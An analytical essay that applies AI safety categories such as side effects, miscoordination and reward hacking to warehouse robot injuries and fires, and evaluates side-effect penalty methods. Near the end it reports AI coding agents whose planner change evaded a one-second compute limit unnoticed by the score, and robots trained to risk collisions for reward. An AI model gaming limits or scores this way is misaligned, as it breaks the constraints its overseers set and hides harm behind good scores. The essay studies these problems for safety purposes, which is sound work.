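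The robots' plastic lids, which caught fire first, also make Andover a poor example of a side effect. Researchers who study side effects often look for a balance between finishing the task and avoiding the harm. According to Logistics Manager's *Ocado fire caused by battery charger fault*, Ocado said that the lid served no practical purpose and that removing it had not affected the robots' efficiency, so the lid involved no such tradeoff. The company also traced the fault to a first-generation charger that it used only at Andover, and giving the robots a better objective would not have prevented the fire.

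Even if conflicting clearances caused the Erith collision, it would be an odd example of a joint side effect, because it stopped the robots from finishing their tasks and the specification covered collisions. Preventing them is one of a route planner's main jobs. Miscoordination is a better label for robots with a common goal that get in each other's way. But Ocado Group has said only that three robots collided, which a worn part could also have caused.

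Congestion is the clearest case of miscoordination. It can't be a side effect by Rustagi and Saisubramanian's definition because delays reduce performance on the task itself, and software that maximizes throughput already accounts for them.

Not all waiting is miscoordination, however. Hammond and colleagues measure miscoordination by how far agents fall short of the best they could do together, and even a perfect plan makes some robots wait. For example, a set of trips might take 100 seconds, when it would take 80 if robots could pass through each other and 92 under the best plan that real robots could follow. Amazon's DeepFleet researchers would report a delay of 20%, but only eight of the 20 lost seconds come from poor coordination. The other 12 are unavoidable with that many robots on that floor.

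Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. Choe's simulations suggest that this decline would be limited on a crowded floor, because giving the software much more computing time recovered only part of the lost throughput.

### Injuries missing from the log

Leaving an injury off the log is a failure of measurement, like the robot switching off its camera, because the injury has already happened. If a site records 80 of the 100 injuries that belong in its log, leaving out another 20 cuts its recorded rate by a quarter without making anyone safer.

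Amodei and colleagues trace some reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the idea from economics that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. Amazon has made injury rates a target by setting public goals for reducing them, and a former regional safety employee told the Senate HELP Committee that "AMCARE teams get pressure from safety leadership to keep numbers down." A 2022 Amazon presentation also appears to count cases that a clinic handles without an outside doctor as successes. The Committee thinks this could encourage staff to avoid referring injured people to outside doctors. Amazon denies using its clinics to hide recordable injuries.

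The log is also an example of limited oversight. OSHA can't examine every injury, so it relies on the employer's own count, which is easier to obtain. Amodei and colleagues warn that relying on easily obtained signals makes side effects worse, because those signals miss harms that a thorough check would catch.

Clinic staff and managers, not robots, may have gamed this measure. The category describes their behavior well, but it also described behavior in factories and hospitals long before anyone applied it to AI.

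### Is a known harm still a side effect?

A serious objection to calling strain injuries a side effect is that teams inside Amazon had linked the pace of work to injuries several times between 2020 and 2022. Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unexpected, and Saisubramanian and colleagues concentrate on side effects that people discover only after a system is in use. The Senate HELP Committee concluded that Amazon was "accepting injuries to its workers as the cost of doing business." On that view, the injuries result from a decision, and calling them a side effect wrongly suggests that an engineer overlooked them.

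The best reply separates what people knew from what the software was built to do. A simple objective for a picking station might be:

score = items picked − *w* × expected strain injuries

An engineer may leave *w* at zero because she has never heard of strain injuries, or because her manager tells her not to change anything even though she has read the Elderwand report. The pods arrive at the same speed in either case. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) covers both cases when it describes side effects as things an AI does "by accident or indifference."

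A company that counted injuries as even a minor harm would set *w* above zero, and its robots would behave differently. On a quiet afternoon, a ten-second gap between pods might delay no orders. If the gap reduced strain even slightly, any positive *w* would justify it. With *w* at zero, the reduced strain doesn't count, so nothing favors adding the gap. Amodei and colleagues warn that an indifferent system may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" in its task.

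This difference would show up in operating data as longer gaps between pods when orders are few. Amazon hasn't published such data or its fleet software's objective, so the claim that the software ignores strain is an inference. The company's lawyers described Soteria's 2022 proposal as "increased use" of pod gapping, which suggests that the software could already space out pods somewhat, though perhaps for other reasons.

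Amazon's algorithms for keeping picks within the power zone complicate the reply further. If they work as the company says, the software partly accounts for strain, through posture rather than pace. That would also show that Amazon's engineers can build ergonomics into software when the company wants them to, which makes the lack of a limit on pace look more like a choice.

The Soteria team's search for a higher pick rate also took injuries into account without giving much weight to reducing them. The team aimed to "maximize rates/productivity" while keeping the likelihood of injury below a threshold. Under a rule like that, if a better workstation cut the risk by 5%, managers could raise the pace until the risk was back at the threshold. The Committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted the higher rate the team calculated.

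Amazon denies that its pace of work causes injuries, and so rejects the premise of the objection. This denial makes "side effect" a better description. If Amazon's leaders sincerely believe the pace is harmless, they can't have knowingly accepted injuries as a consequence, and any harm comes from a mistaken belief. But the denial explains the decisions of 2022 better than those of 2020. Leaders turned down Soteria's first proposals out of concern for productivity, and the Committee found no sign that anyone at Amazon questioned Soteria's methods at the time.

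Another argument for treating an accepted harm as unproblematic doesn't transfer well to a warehouse. Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that if users learn about a side effect, see that it is unavoidable and keep the system anyway, the side effect doesn't show that the system's objective conflicts with human values. But the user that accepts the warehouse system is Amazon, while the person with the sore shoulder is a picker, and Amazon had options for reducing the strain that it didn't try. Amodei and colleagues say that the real aim is to avoid negative externalities, meaning harm to other people's interests. By that standard, Amazon's acceptance of the harm to pickers doesn't show that it is unproblematic.

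"Side effect" fairly describes what the software probably does, but it is misleading as a description of the company's decisions. From 2020 on, Amazon's leaders had serious, though disputed, evidence of a risk and chose to keep the pace of work, which is closer to accepting a risk than to having an accident. The distinction also matters legally, because evidence that an employer had reason to expect a harm helps OSHA prove that the employer recognized the hazard.

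### What the categories leave out

Much of the harm in these records reaches workers through managers and targets. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that systems that only make recommendations usually have limited potential for harm compared with systems that control machines directly. Amazon's staffing software only makes recommendations, but managers have been under pressure to follow them. Software that flags slow workers for discipline can also make pickers reach faster, even if it doesn't control any robots.

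This fits the categories if we treat the whole company as the system and ask what its objective leaves out, but the same approach works equally well for a sewing factory with a quota and no robots, so it doesn't describe anything particular to AI.

Hammond and colleagues' idea of conflict may be more useful here, although their report is about AI agents. They define a conflict as a situation in which all the parties could have been better off. Soteria's job rotation trial at one warehouse ended with fewer strain injuries and a higher pick rate. If that result held up elsewhere, the old arrangement would fit the definition, since both the company and its workers could have been better off.

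The categories also fit slow damage poorly. A vase breaks at one moment, because of one movement. By contrast, if 100 pickers each worked 2,000 hours a year at the 2021 average of 266 items an hour, they would pick about 53 million items. Three recordable strain injuries among them would amount to one for every 18 million picks, and no single pick would be to blame for an injury. None of the seven properties covers how long a harm takes to appear. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention delayed effects on health, but as a subject for future work on software that advises people.

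Robots can also prevent one kind of harm while causing another. Burtch and colleagues found fewer lost-time cases at robotic centers but more cases without lost time. Counting only the increase as a side effect would make the robots look worse than they are, but subtracting the decrease from the increase would treat a broken hip and a sore wrist as equally serious. The size of the side effect also depends on what the robotic center is compared with. It may be safer in some ways than a traditional center but more dangerous than the same robotic center with slower pods.

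Ordinary hardware faults fall outside the categories by design. Amodei and colleagues cover only errors in objectives, learning and other parts of machine learning systems. Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that could arise in much the same way with a single AI system. Both papers would therefore exclude the faulty charger that led to the most expensive accident in these records.

### How safety engineers sort accidents

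Official injury codes describe how something hurt a person, but not why. RecallCheck's copy of the Missouri record classifies the accident as a worker struck by rolling equipment "other than powered vehicle," although the equipment was an automatic guided vehicle. Less than three months later, a pole on another guided vehicle hit a UPS worker in Texas, and RecallCheck lists that as a strike by a powered vehicle. A search for one code would miss the other case. Neither code shows whether a sensor failed or the vehicle worked as designed.

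Investigators of individual deaths expect to find more than one cause. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* explains that the US program that examined the bottling plant death identifies the factors that contributed to a fatal injury and uses them to recommend ways to prevent similar deaths. Safety engineers also ask which defenses should have stopped an accident and why each one failed. At Andover, the answers would include smoke detection that failed and sprinklers that staff turned off. The Hampshire authority summed up its findings as "system failure and human factors." Amodei and colleagues' categories are based on where the design of an AI system went wrong, and at Andover there may be no such point.

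*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that engineers can't make AI systems safe with software safety methods alone, because only some of those methods apply to AI. For the fires and vehicle accidents in these records, the greater difficulty is that the AI safety categories cover only a few of them, while safety engineering covers nearly all. The same book notes that a later survey of AI safety widened the subject to include monitoring and systemic effects, which brings the field closer to what accident investigators already do.

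The AI safety categories have the most to add on strain injuries. Accident investigations start from an event, and a shoulder injury that develops over 18 months may never involve one. Ergonomists can measure the load on a worker's body, but they may have no access to the software that schedules the pods. An engineer who reads that software's objective can check, before anyone is hurt, whether it gives any value to rest.

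## Could the methods built to limit side effects have prevented these harms?

These methods could probably have prevented only a few of the harms. Most of them penalize a robot for changing its surroundings, so they work only on changes that the software represents and that a different decision would have avoided. Scheduling software generally has no data on the strain on a picker's back, and no routing decision caused the electrical arc that started the Andover fire. For nearly all the harms on record, a fixed limit or ordinary engineering would have been a more direct remedy. The methods are more useful for fleets with learned routing, which may cause harms that nobody thought to forbid.

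### Penalties for closing off options

A designer who forbids harms one at a time will miss some. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a general penalty instead, which the designer subtracts from the robot's reward at each step:

total reward = *r* − *β* × *d*

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *d* is the amount by which the robot has changed the world compared with a baseline, and *β* is a weight that the designer chooses. In relative reachability, *d* is the average loss of access to other possible states of the world:

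*d* = average over all states *s* of max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*), 0)

*R*(*x*, *s*) measures how easily the robot could get from state *x* to state *s*. If nothing is random, it equals *γ*^*N*, where *N* is the number of steps on the shortest route and *γ* is a number slightly below 1. *R* is 1 if the robot is already in state *s* and 0 if it can never get there. The "max" means that only losses of access count.

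Suppose a box has fallen in a robot's path, *γ* is 0.9, and the robot's world has ten possible states. Four of them are two steps away, so each has a reachability of 0.81. If the robot shoves the box into a corner and can't get it out again, it loses access to all four, and *d* is 4 × 0.81 ÷ 10, or 0.32. If it pushes the box aside and each of the four states is now three steps away, *d* is only 0.03, so the penalty is a tenth of the one for the change it can't undo.

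The choice of baseline also matters. Comparing the world with its starting state penalizes the robot even for changes it didn't cause. In one test world, a robot with this baseline takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to keep a hungry person from eating it. When the baseline is instead a world in which the robot never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt collects its reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the robot hadn't acted. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing for that one step, and project both outcomes forward to include delayed effects.

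Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced access to states with the ability to achieve other goals. Their method is attainable utility preservation:

adjusted reward = *r*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × penalty ÷ scale

penalty = sum over all side goals *i* of |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, nothing)|

*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the robot could collect for side goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*. The scale is the total it could collect for all the side goals if it did nothing for a step, and *λ* sets how cautious the robot is. The robot doesn't pursue the side goals. The method includes them because a drastic action, such as breaking an expensive machine, changes the robot's ability to achieve many goals at once, including ones the designer never considered.

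The side goals can be random, and as few as five were enough when Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. In one world, a person paced across the robot's path. An ordinary robot bumped into the person, while a robot with the penalty reached its goal without contact. A version that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model avoided the side effect in all five worlds. Relative reachability failed in two, but Turner and colleagues attribute this to its baseline and the fact that it ignores gains, and they expect it to pass with their choices on both. A robot with *λ* above 1 was so cautious that it never reached its goal.

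A warehouse is much larger than these grids. On a floor with 691 free cells, 100 robots have about 10^280 possible arrangements, which relative reachability would have to compare in pairs. Attainable utility preservation should scale better, since it needs only one set of values for each side goal. Filling orders also requires irreversible changes, because every item that leaves on a truck puts some states out of reach. So the penalty has to be small enough for orders to ship but large enough to discourage other side effects.

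*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the weight automatically, raising it after a harmful outcome and lowering it after a safe one. This method depends on learning promptly whether an action did harm, which is rarely possible when the harm is a strained shoulder.

### Dividing blame among robots

Those methods treat the robot as a single agent. Rustagi and Saisubramanian developed theirs, RECON, for harms that several robots cause together. A central monitor estimates the joint penalty for the robots' plans, RECON divides it among them, and the robots with the most blame replan. The monitor needs a model of the harm beforehand, either from its designers or from human feedback. Robot *i*'s share of the penalty is:

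*Bᵢ* = *P* × *bᵢ* ÷ (sum of *b* over all robots)

*bᵢ* = ½ × (*P*max + *ε* + *P* − *Pᵢ*)

*P* is the current joint penalty, and *P*max is the largest possible. *Pᵢ* is the lowest penalty that could have resulted from changing only robot *i*'s contribution, for example by having it carry a smaller shelf. The tiny number *ε* prevents division by zero.

In the tests, the joint penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of robots involved. Suppose that *N* large shelves in a corridor carry a penalty of 10 × ln(*N* + 1), and that robots A and B each have a large shelf while robot C has a small one that bothers nobody. The joint penalty is 10 × ln 3, or 11.0. With a small shelf for A it would have been 6.9, and with three large shelves it would have been 13.9. That gives:

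*b* for A and for B = ½ × (13.9 + 11.0 − 6.9) = 9.0

*b* for C = ½ × (13.9 + 11.0 − 11.0) = 6.9

A and B each get about 4 points of the penalty, and C gets about 3, even though C couldn't have reduced the harm. The formula ranks the robots correctly, but it narrows the differences between them by adding *P*max to every robot's score. If all 25 robots in a fleet could carry large shelves and two of them were carrying them in the corridor, those two would each get only 12% more blame than the others.

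The logarithm also fits the corridor poorly. Rustagi and Saisubramanian chose it because an eleventh robot hardly worsens a corridor that ten already block. But it gives the first shelf the largest penalty, 6.9 of the 11.0 points, although they assume that one robot alone does little or no harm. A better curve would stay near zero for one shelf and rise steeply at the second.

Each robot that replans reduces its blame only as far as it can without doing its task less well. Some harm can remain even when every robot replans, because there may be no harmless way to do the job equally well. A designer can allow slack, a set loss of task performance in exchange for less harm.

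Rustagi and Saisubramanian simulated a warehouse, a kitchen and a seabed, with five layouts of each. In fleets of 25, they let between 10% and 100% of the robots replan, starting with the most blamed, and found that their method, RECON, reduced harm without changing a large part of the fleet. With half of each fleet replanning, RECON did better than two existing methods at every fleet size they tried. One, difference reward, penalizes each robot by the difference between the actual penalty and a counterfactual one. The other, considerate reward, adds a term to each robot's reward for its effect on others.

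For 100 warehouse robots, RECON took about 12 minutes, compared with 10 for difference reward and 9 for considerate reward. That would be too slow for a fleet that constantly assigns new tasks, unless the robots could reuse penalties computed earlier. Two versions of RECON that learn to predict penalties for new situations took 16 and 19 minutes.

The only test on physical robots used two robots and the seabed task instead of the warehouse one. With their original plans, the robots had a side-effect rate of 40%. The rate was 39% with difference reward, 47% with considerate reward and 10% with one of the versions of RECON that predict penalties. The map made some side effects unavoidable. RECON's improvement is large, but a test with two robots can't show how the method would work in a fleet of hundreds.

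### Does a blocked corridor resemble the harms on record?

In the simulated warehouse, robots with large shelves block a corridor, which only inconveniences workers. None of the recorded harms closely resembles this. Few people walk among the robots on a fenced floor, and the congestion that researchers have studied mostly delays other robots. At Andover, the grid itself kept firefighters from reaching its middle, and would have done so even with every robot parked. Blocked corridors are more likely on open floors, where they would matter most during an evacuation.

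If an operator knows about the problem, a simpler solution is to let only one large shelf into the corridor at a time. Engineers already use rules like this to prevent deadlocks, and a rule is easier to check than a share of blame. RECON would be more useful for a harm that no simple rule describes.

Strain on pickers is in one way a better example of a joint side effect than the corridor. One robot bringing one pod does the picker no measurable harm, but a steady stream of robots may, even though every robot completes its task. Assigning blame to individual robots would still help little, because every robot feeding the station would get about the same share. The central scheduling software could space out the pods without assigning blame.

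### A station fed at 266 items an hour

In Project Elderwand, Amazon's internal study of picking, the average picker took 266 items an hour, above the study's upper limit of 216. Suppose, for example, that the fleet software can either send the next pod to a station immediately or hold it for a few seconds.

A penalty on changes to shelves and floor space wouldn't favor either choice. The pod visits the station and returns to storage in both cases, so the robots lose no options, and the faster choice is still preferred because it completes more orders. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that many methods for avoiding side effects depend on the agent's representation of the world, which may include only what matters to its task. *SOAR* (2026), for example, describes a scheduler for fleets that carry shelves. It defines a robot by its position and the shelf it is carrying, and an order by its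 arrival time and list of items. Neither definition has a variable for the picker's condition.

A penalty could include the picker's future capacity. *Be Considerate* (2021) argues that an agent should consider the future welfare and agency of others, not just its own abilities. The side goal would then be one of the picker's, such as reaching the top of a pod without pain next month. Holding the pod back would score better if the pause preserved some of that ability. The designer should count only losses, because Turner and colleagues' formula also penalizes improvements, so it would penalize the robots for a schedule that let a sore shoulder recover.

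Gomez Andreu, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Leave It Better Than Found*, tested a similar idea between robots that work one after the other. The first robot maximizes:

*J* + *α* × *V*(*x*)

*J* is a robot's own expected reward, *x* is the state in which it leaves the workspace, *V*(*x*) is the reward the next robot can expect from that state, and *α* is a weight. In one simulated warehouse, the first robot drops an object in a transfer area and the second takes it to a shelf. Across all the tests, the second robot's success rate rose by an average of 27.9 percentage points, and by 48.5 in the most constrained case, while the first robot was no less successful.

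The second robot can send the first the *V* it learned in training, but a picker has no equivalent to send, so someone would have to build one for her. The method also gives *V* less weight in situations unlike those in the second robot's training, because *V*'s estimates are unreliable there. That is sensible between robots, but if the method were applied to a worker, the fleet would give her less consideration in unfamiliar conditions.

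Researchers have built models of workers' fatigue. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) reviews systems that estimate the load on a person from posture, energy use or electrical signals in the shoulder muscles. One hands a worker's tasks to a robot when fatigue passes a safe limit and returns them once the worker has recovered. *Synergy Over Spiral* (2025), on picking with collaborative robots, notes that researchers often treat physical fatigue as a cost that accumulates with exertion.

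In the simplest such model, each pick would add one unit of fatigue, and the body would recover from 216 units an hour. A picker working at 266 picks an hour would build up 50 units every hour. To end each hour with no fatigue, she could work at her usual speed for 49 minutes and rest for 11. This model is equivalent to the 216-item limit, but with more freedom over when to rest.

Injury is much harder to model than fatigue. If 100 pickers have a total of three strain injuries a year, delivering a pod from which someone takes four items has about a 1 in 4.4 million chance of leading to one. Holding the pod back changes that chance by only a small fraction. Software would need an enormous number of deliveries, matched to health records from months later, to learn the difference from experience.

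Asking the pickers wouldn't solve this either. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes robots that learn about side effects by choosing among several kinds of human feedback. That suits harms people notice at once, such as a scratched wall, but a picker with a sore shoulder couldn't identify which of last month's pods caused it. Saisubramanian and colleagues also warn that feedback can be delayed or biased, and a picker who fears being written up has a reason not to report pain.

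A plain cap avoids all of this. The software already counts picks, so it can stop at 216 an hour without any data on the picker's body. The cost is easy to calculate:

(266 − 216) ÷ 266 = 19% of the station's output

The cap could take other forms. The Senate HELP Committee found a July 2021 Amazon document that mentions earlier research suggesting a limit of 1,900 items a shift. Amazon had decided against that number and limited the time people spent in one position instead. OSHA inspectors have also recommended fewer repetitions at several Amazon warehouses, and longer or more frequent breaks at some.

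### What would a penalty choose?

A cap applies whatever the injury risk, but a penalty favors a slower pace only if the injuries avoided outweigh the lost output. Suppose 100 pickers each work 2,000 hours a year and have three strain injuries a year between them. Slowing from 266 items an hour to 216 means ten million fewer picks a year. If Elderwand's estimate of how risk rises with picks is right, it also prevents 3% to 4% of injuries, or about one every ten years. If the score is items picked minus *w* × expected injuries, the slower pace scores higher only when *w* is above roughly 100 million items per injury. If the 19.1% reduction in injuries given in the same Amazon document is right instead, the threshold is about 17 million.

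The result can even reverse if the company hires more people to make up the lost output. It would need about 124 pickers instead of 100. By the lower estimate, each would be slightly safer, but the group would have 3.6 injuries a year instead of three. By the higher estimate, each picker's risk would fall by almost a fifth and the total would stay at three. So a penalty on total injuries would favor the faster pace or neither, while a penalty on each worker's risk would favor the slower one. The designer has to make that choice, and no formula for side effects settles it. (The extra pickers might otherwise have had jobs with risks of their own, so the higher total isn't necessarily a net loss.)

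If late orders become more costly around Prime Day and *w* stays the same, a penalty protects pickers less just when injury rates are highest, while a cap still applies unless a manager lifts it. On quiet afternoons the penalty may do better, because it can favor longer gaps between pods even at rates well below 216.

Neither looks as good as job rotation, which cut strain disorders in Amazon's small trial without a lasting loss of speed. But a fleet penalty could not have led to this remedy, because robots can't move people between jobs.

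### Repairs, fires and collisions

Saisubramanian and colleagues note that the methods they survey generally target significant harms that are not critical to safety. For critical ones, designers typically change the system itself. The recorded accidents support that division:

| Harm | Could a penalty have helped? | More direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Strain at picking stations | Yes, with a model of injury | A cap on pace, or job rotation |
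| Maintenance worker hit by a second vehicle | Only with data on where he was | Closing the lane, plus lockout |
| Worker crushed by a driverless forklift | Only with data on where he was | Restarting by hand after every stop |
| Andover charging fire | No | Safer materials, detection and sprinklers |
| Erith collision | Unclear, since the cause is unknown | Enforced separation, with more room for error |

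In Turner and colleagues' test, the robot avoided the pacing person because the grid included that person's position. The man at the bottling plant was probably outside his forklift's sensor field, so a penalty could not have taken him into account. In the Missouri accident, the control system may or may not have had a record of the repair. If it did, a hard constraint would have been enough, because the route planner could have treated the cells around the stalled vehicle as blocked until the technician reported that he had left.

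Closing part of a floor can be disruptive, though. *Late Autumn* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a fleet on a floor modeled on a real warehouse, where a single cell connects the two halves. Closing that cell for a repair would cut the floor in two. A manager under pressure to ship orders might be tempted to leave it open during the repair, so the layout should have a second route between the halves.

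At Andover, the fire started while the robot was charging. Either formula would have assigned an enormous penalty to burning down the building, but a penalty can only change decisions, and nobody has identified a decision by the fleet software that would have prevented the arc. The accident also undermines both methods' assumption that doing nothing is a safe baseline. The direct remedies were Ocado's later changes to materials and detection, along with staff leaving the sprinklers on.

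In *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026), robots receive one penalty during training when a collision begins and another for every step that they stay in contact. Robots trained with any such penalty can still risk a collision to save time. If a collision loses 10 points and a shortcut gains 1, taking the shortcut raises the expected score whenever the chance of a collision is below 10%. A larger penalty lowers that threshold but never brings it to zero.

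Weighting penalties too heavily can also stop a fleet from working. Turner and colleagues' robot gave up on its goal once the penalty weight *λ* passed 1. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on training AI with penalties that a program can verify, found that using a penalty without a task reward led to zero success in every run.

Under a hard constraint, a robot can't accept a side effect in exchange for more reward. In one shelf-moving task from *JaxRobotarium* (2025), software for training and testing teams of robots, collisions don't affect the reward. The task's settings turn on a barrier function, which changes a robot's commands before they bring it too close to another robot. Ocado also had a hard constraint at Erith, where each robot needed permission to enter its next square, but three robots still collided. A software rule can't keep robots apart if one slips, brakes late or reports the wrong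 position, so a fleet also needs physical space between robots and a way to contain a fire.

### Harms that nobody has listed

Every remedy in the table depends on someone having recognized the harm. Engineers can cap picks or close a lane because they have injury logs and accident reports. They have no comparable list of harms for routing software that is still changing, so general penalties have an advantage over caps there. For example, Turner and colleagues' robot avoided the pacing person although its designers had not specified that it should avoid people.

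Such software is already in development. Tang and colleagues gave AI coding agents the route planner for their simulated warehouse and asked them to increase throughput. Over six campaigns of 100 scored attempts each, the agents raised it by between 22% and 60%. In three campaigns, they independently found that robots were getting stuck in aisles one cell wide, and gave priority to robots leaving them.

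The simulator rejected any move that would put two robots in the same cell or make them swap places. Reviewers confirmed that none of the 102 changes that set a new best score altered this check, so the new planners couldn't gain speed by letting robots collide. But the score covered only throughput. Tang and colleagues didn't measure delays to individual orders, energy use or wear on the robots, and acknowledge that the agents could have made any of these worse. The simulation also had no workers. At a station with a human picker, extra throughput would mean more picks an hour unless the company added stations.

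The score also failed to reflect other problems. Reviewers found that one new routine could search for 0.88 seconds and then start another search with a new one-second allowance, although the whole calculation was limited to one second. Some gains also depended on the mix of tasks. When outbound deliveries rose from half of tasks to 80%, four of the six planners beat the original by only 3% to 10%, and the other two did 6% worse.

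Teams of language models show a similar problem. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes group failures that nobody could predict by examining one agent, because they come from how agents adapt to incentives. Robots that follow a central plan have less freedom to adapt this way than separately trained robots would.

Blame assignment doesn't help with unlisted harms, because its monitor needs a model of the harm in advance. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation don't need one, but they can detect only changes to things in the software's model. For example, a new planner might learn to park idle robots where technicians enter the floor. Either method could penalize that only if the model included the technicians' access as well as robots, shelves and orders.

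For now, the methods may be more practical for testing than for controlling a live fleet. An operator could run the old and new planners on the same simulated day and compare how each affects side goals such as a technician's walking time, the longest wait for an order and the shortest pause between pods at a station. The operator wouldn't need to choose *λ* or to compute penalties while the robots were moving. If the new planner shipped 40% more orders but cut the shortest pause from four seconds to one, an engineer could find out before anyone worked a shift with it.
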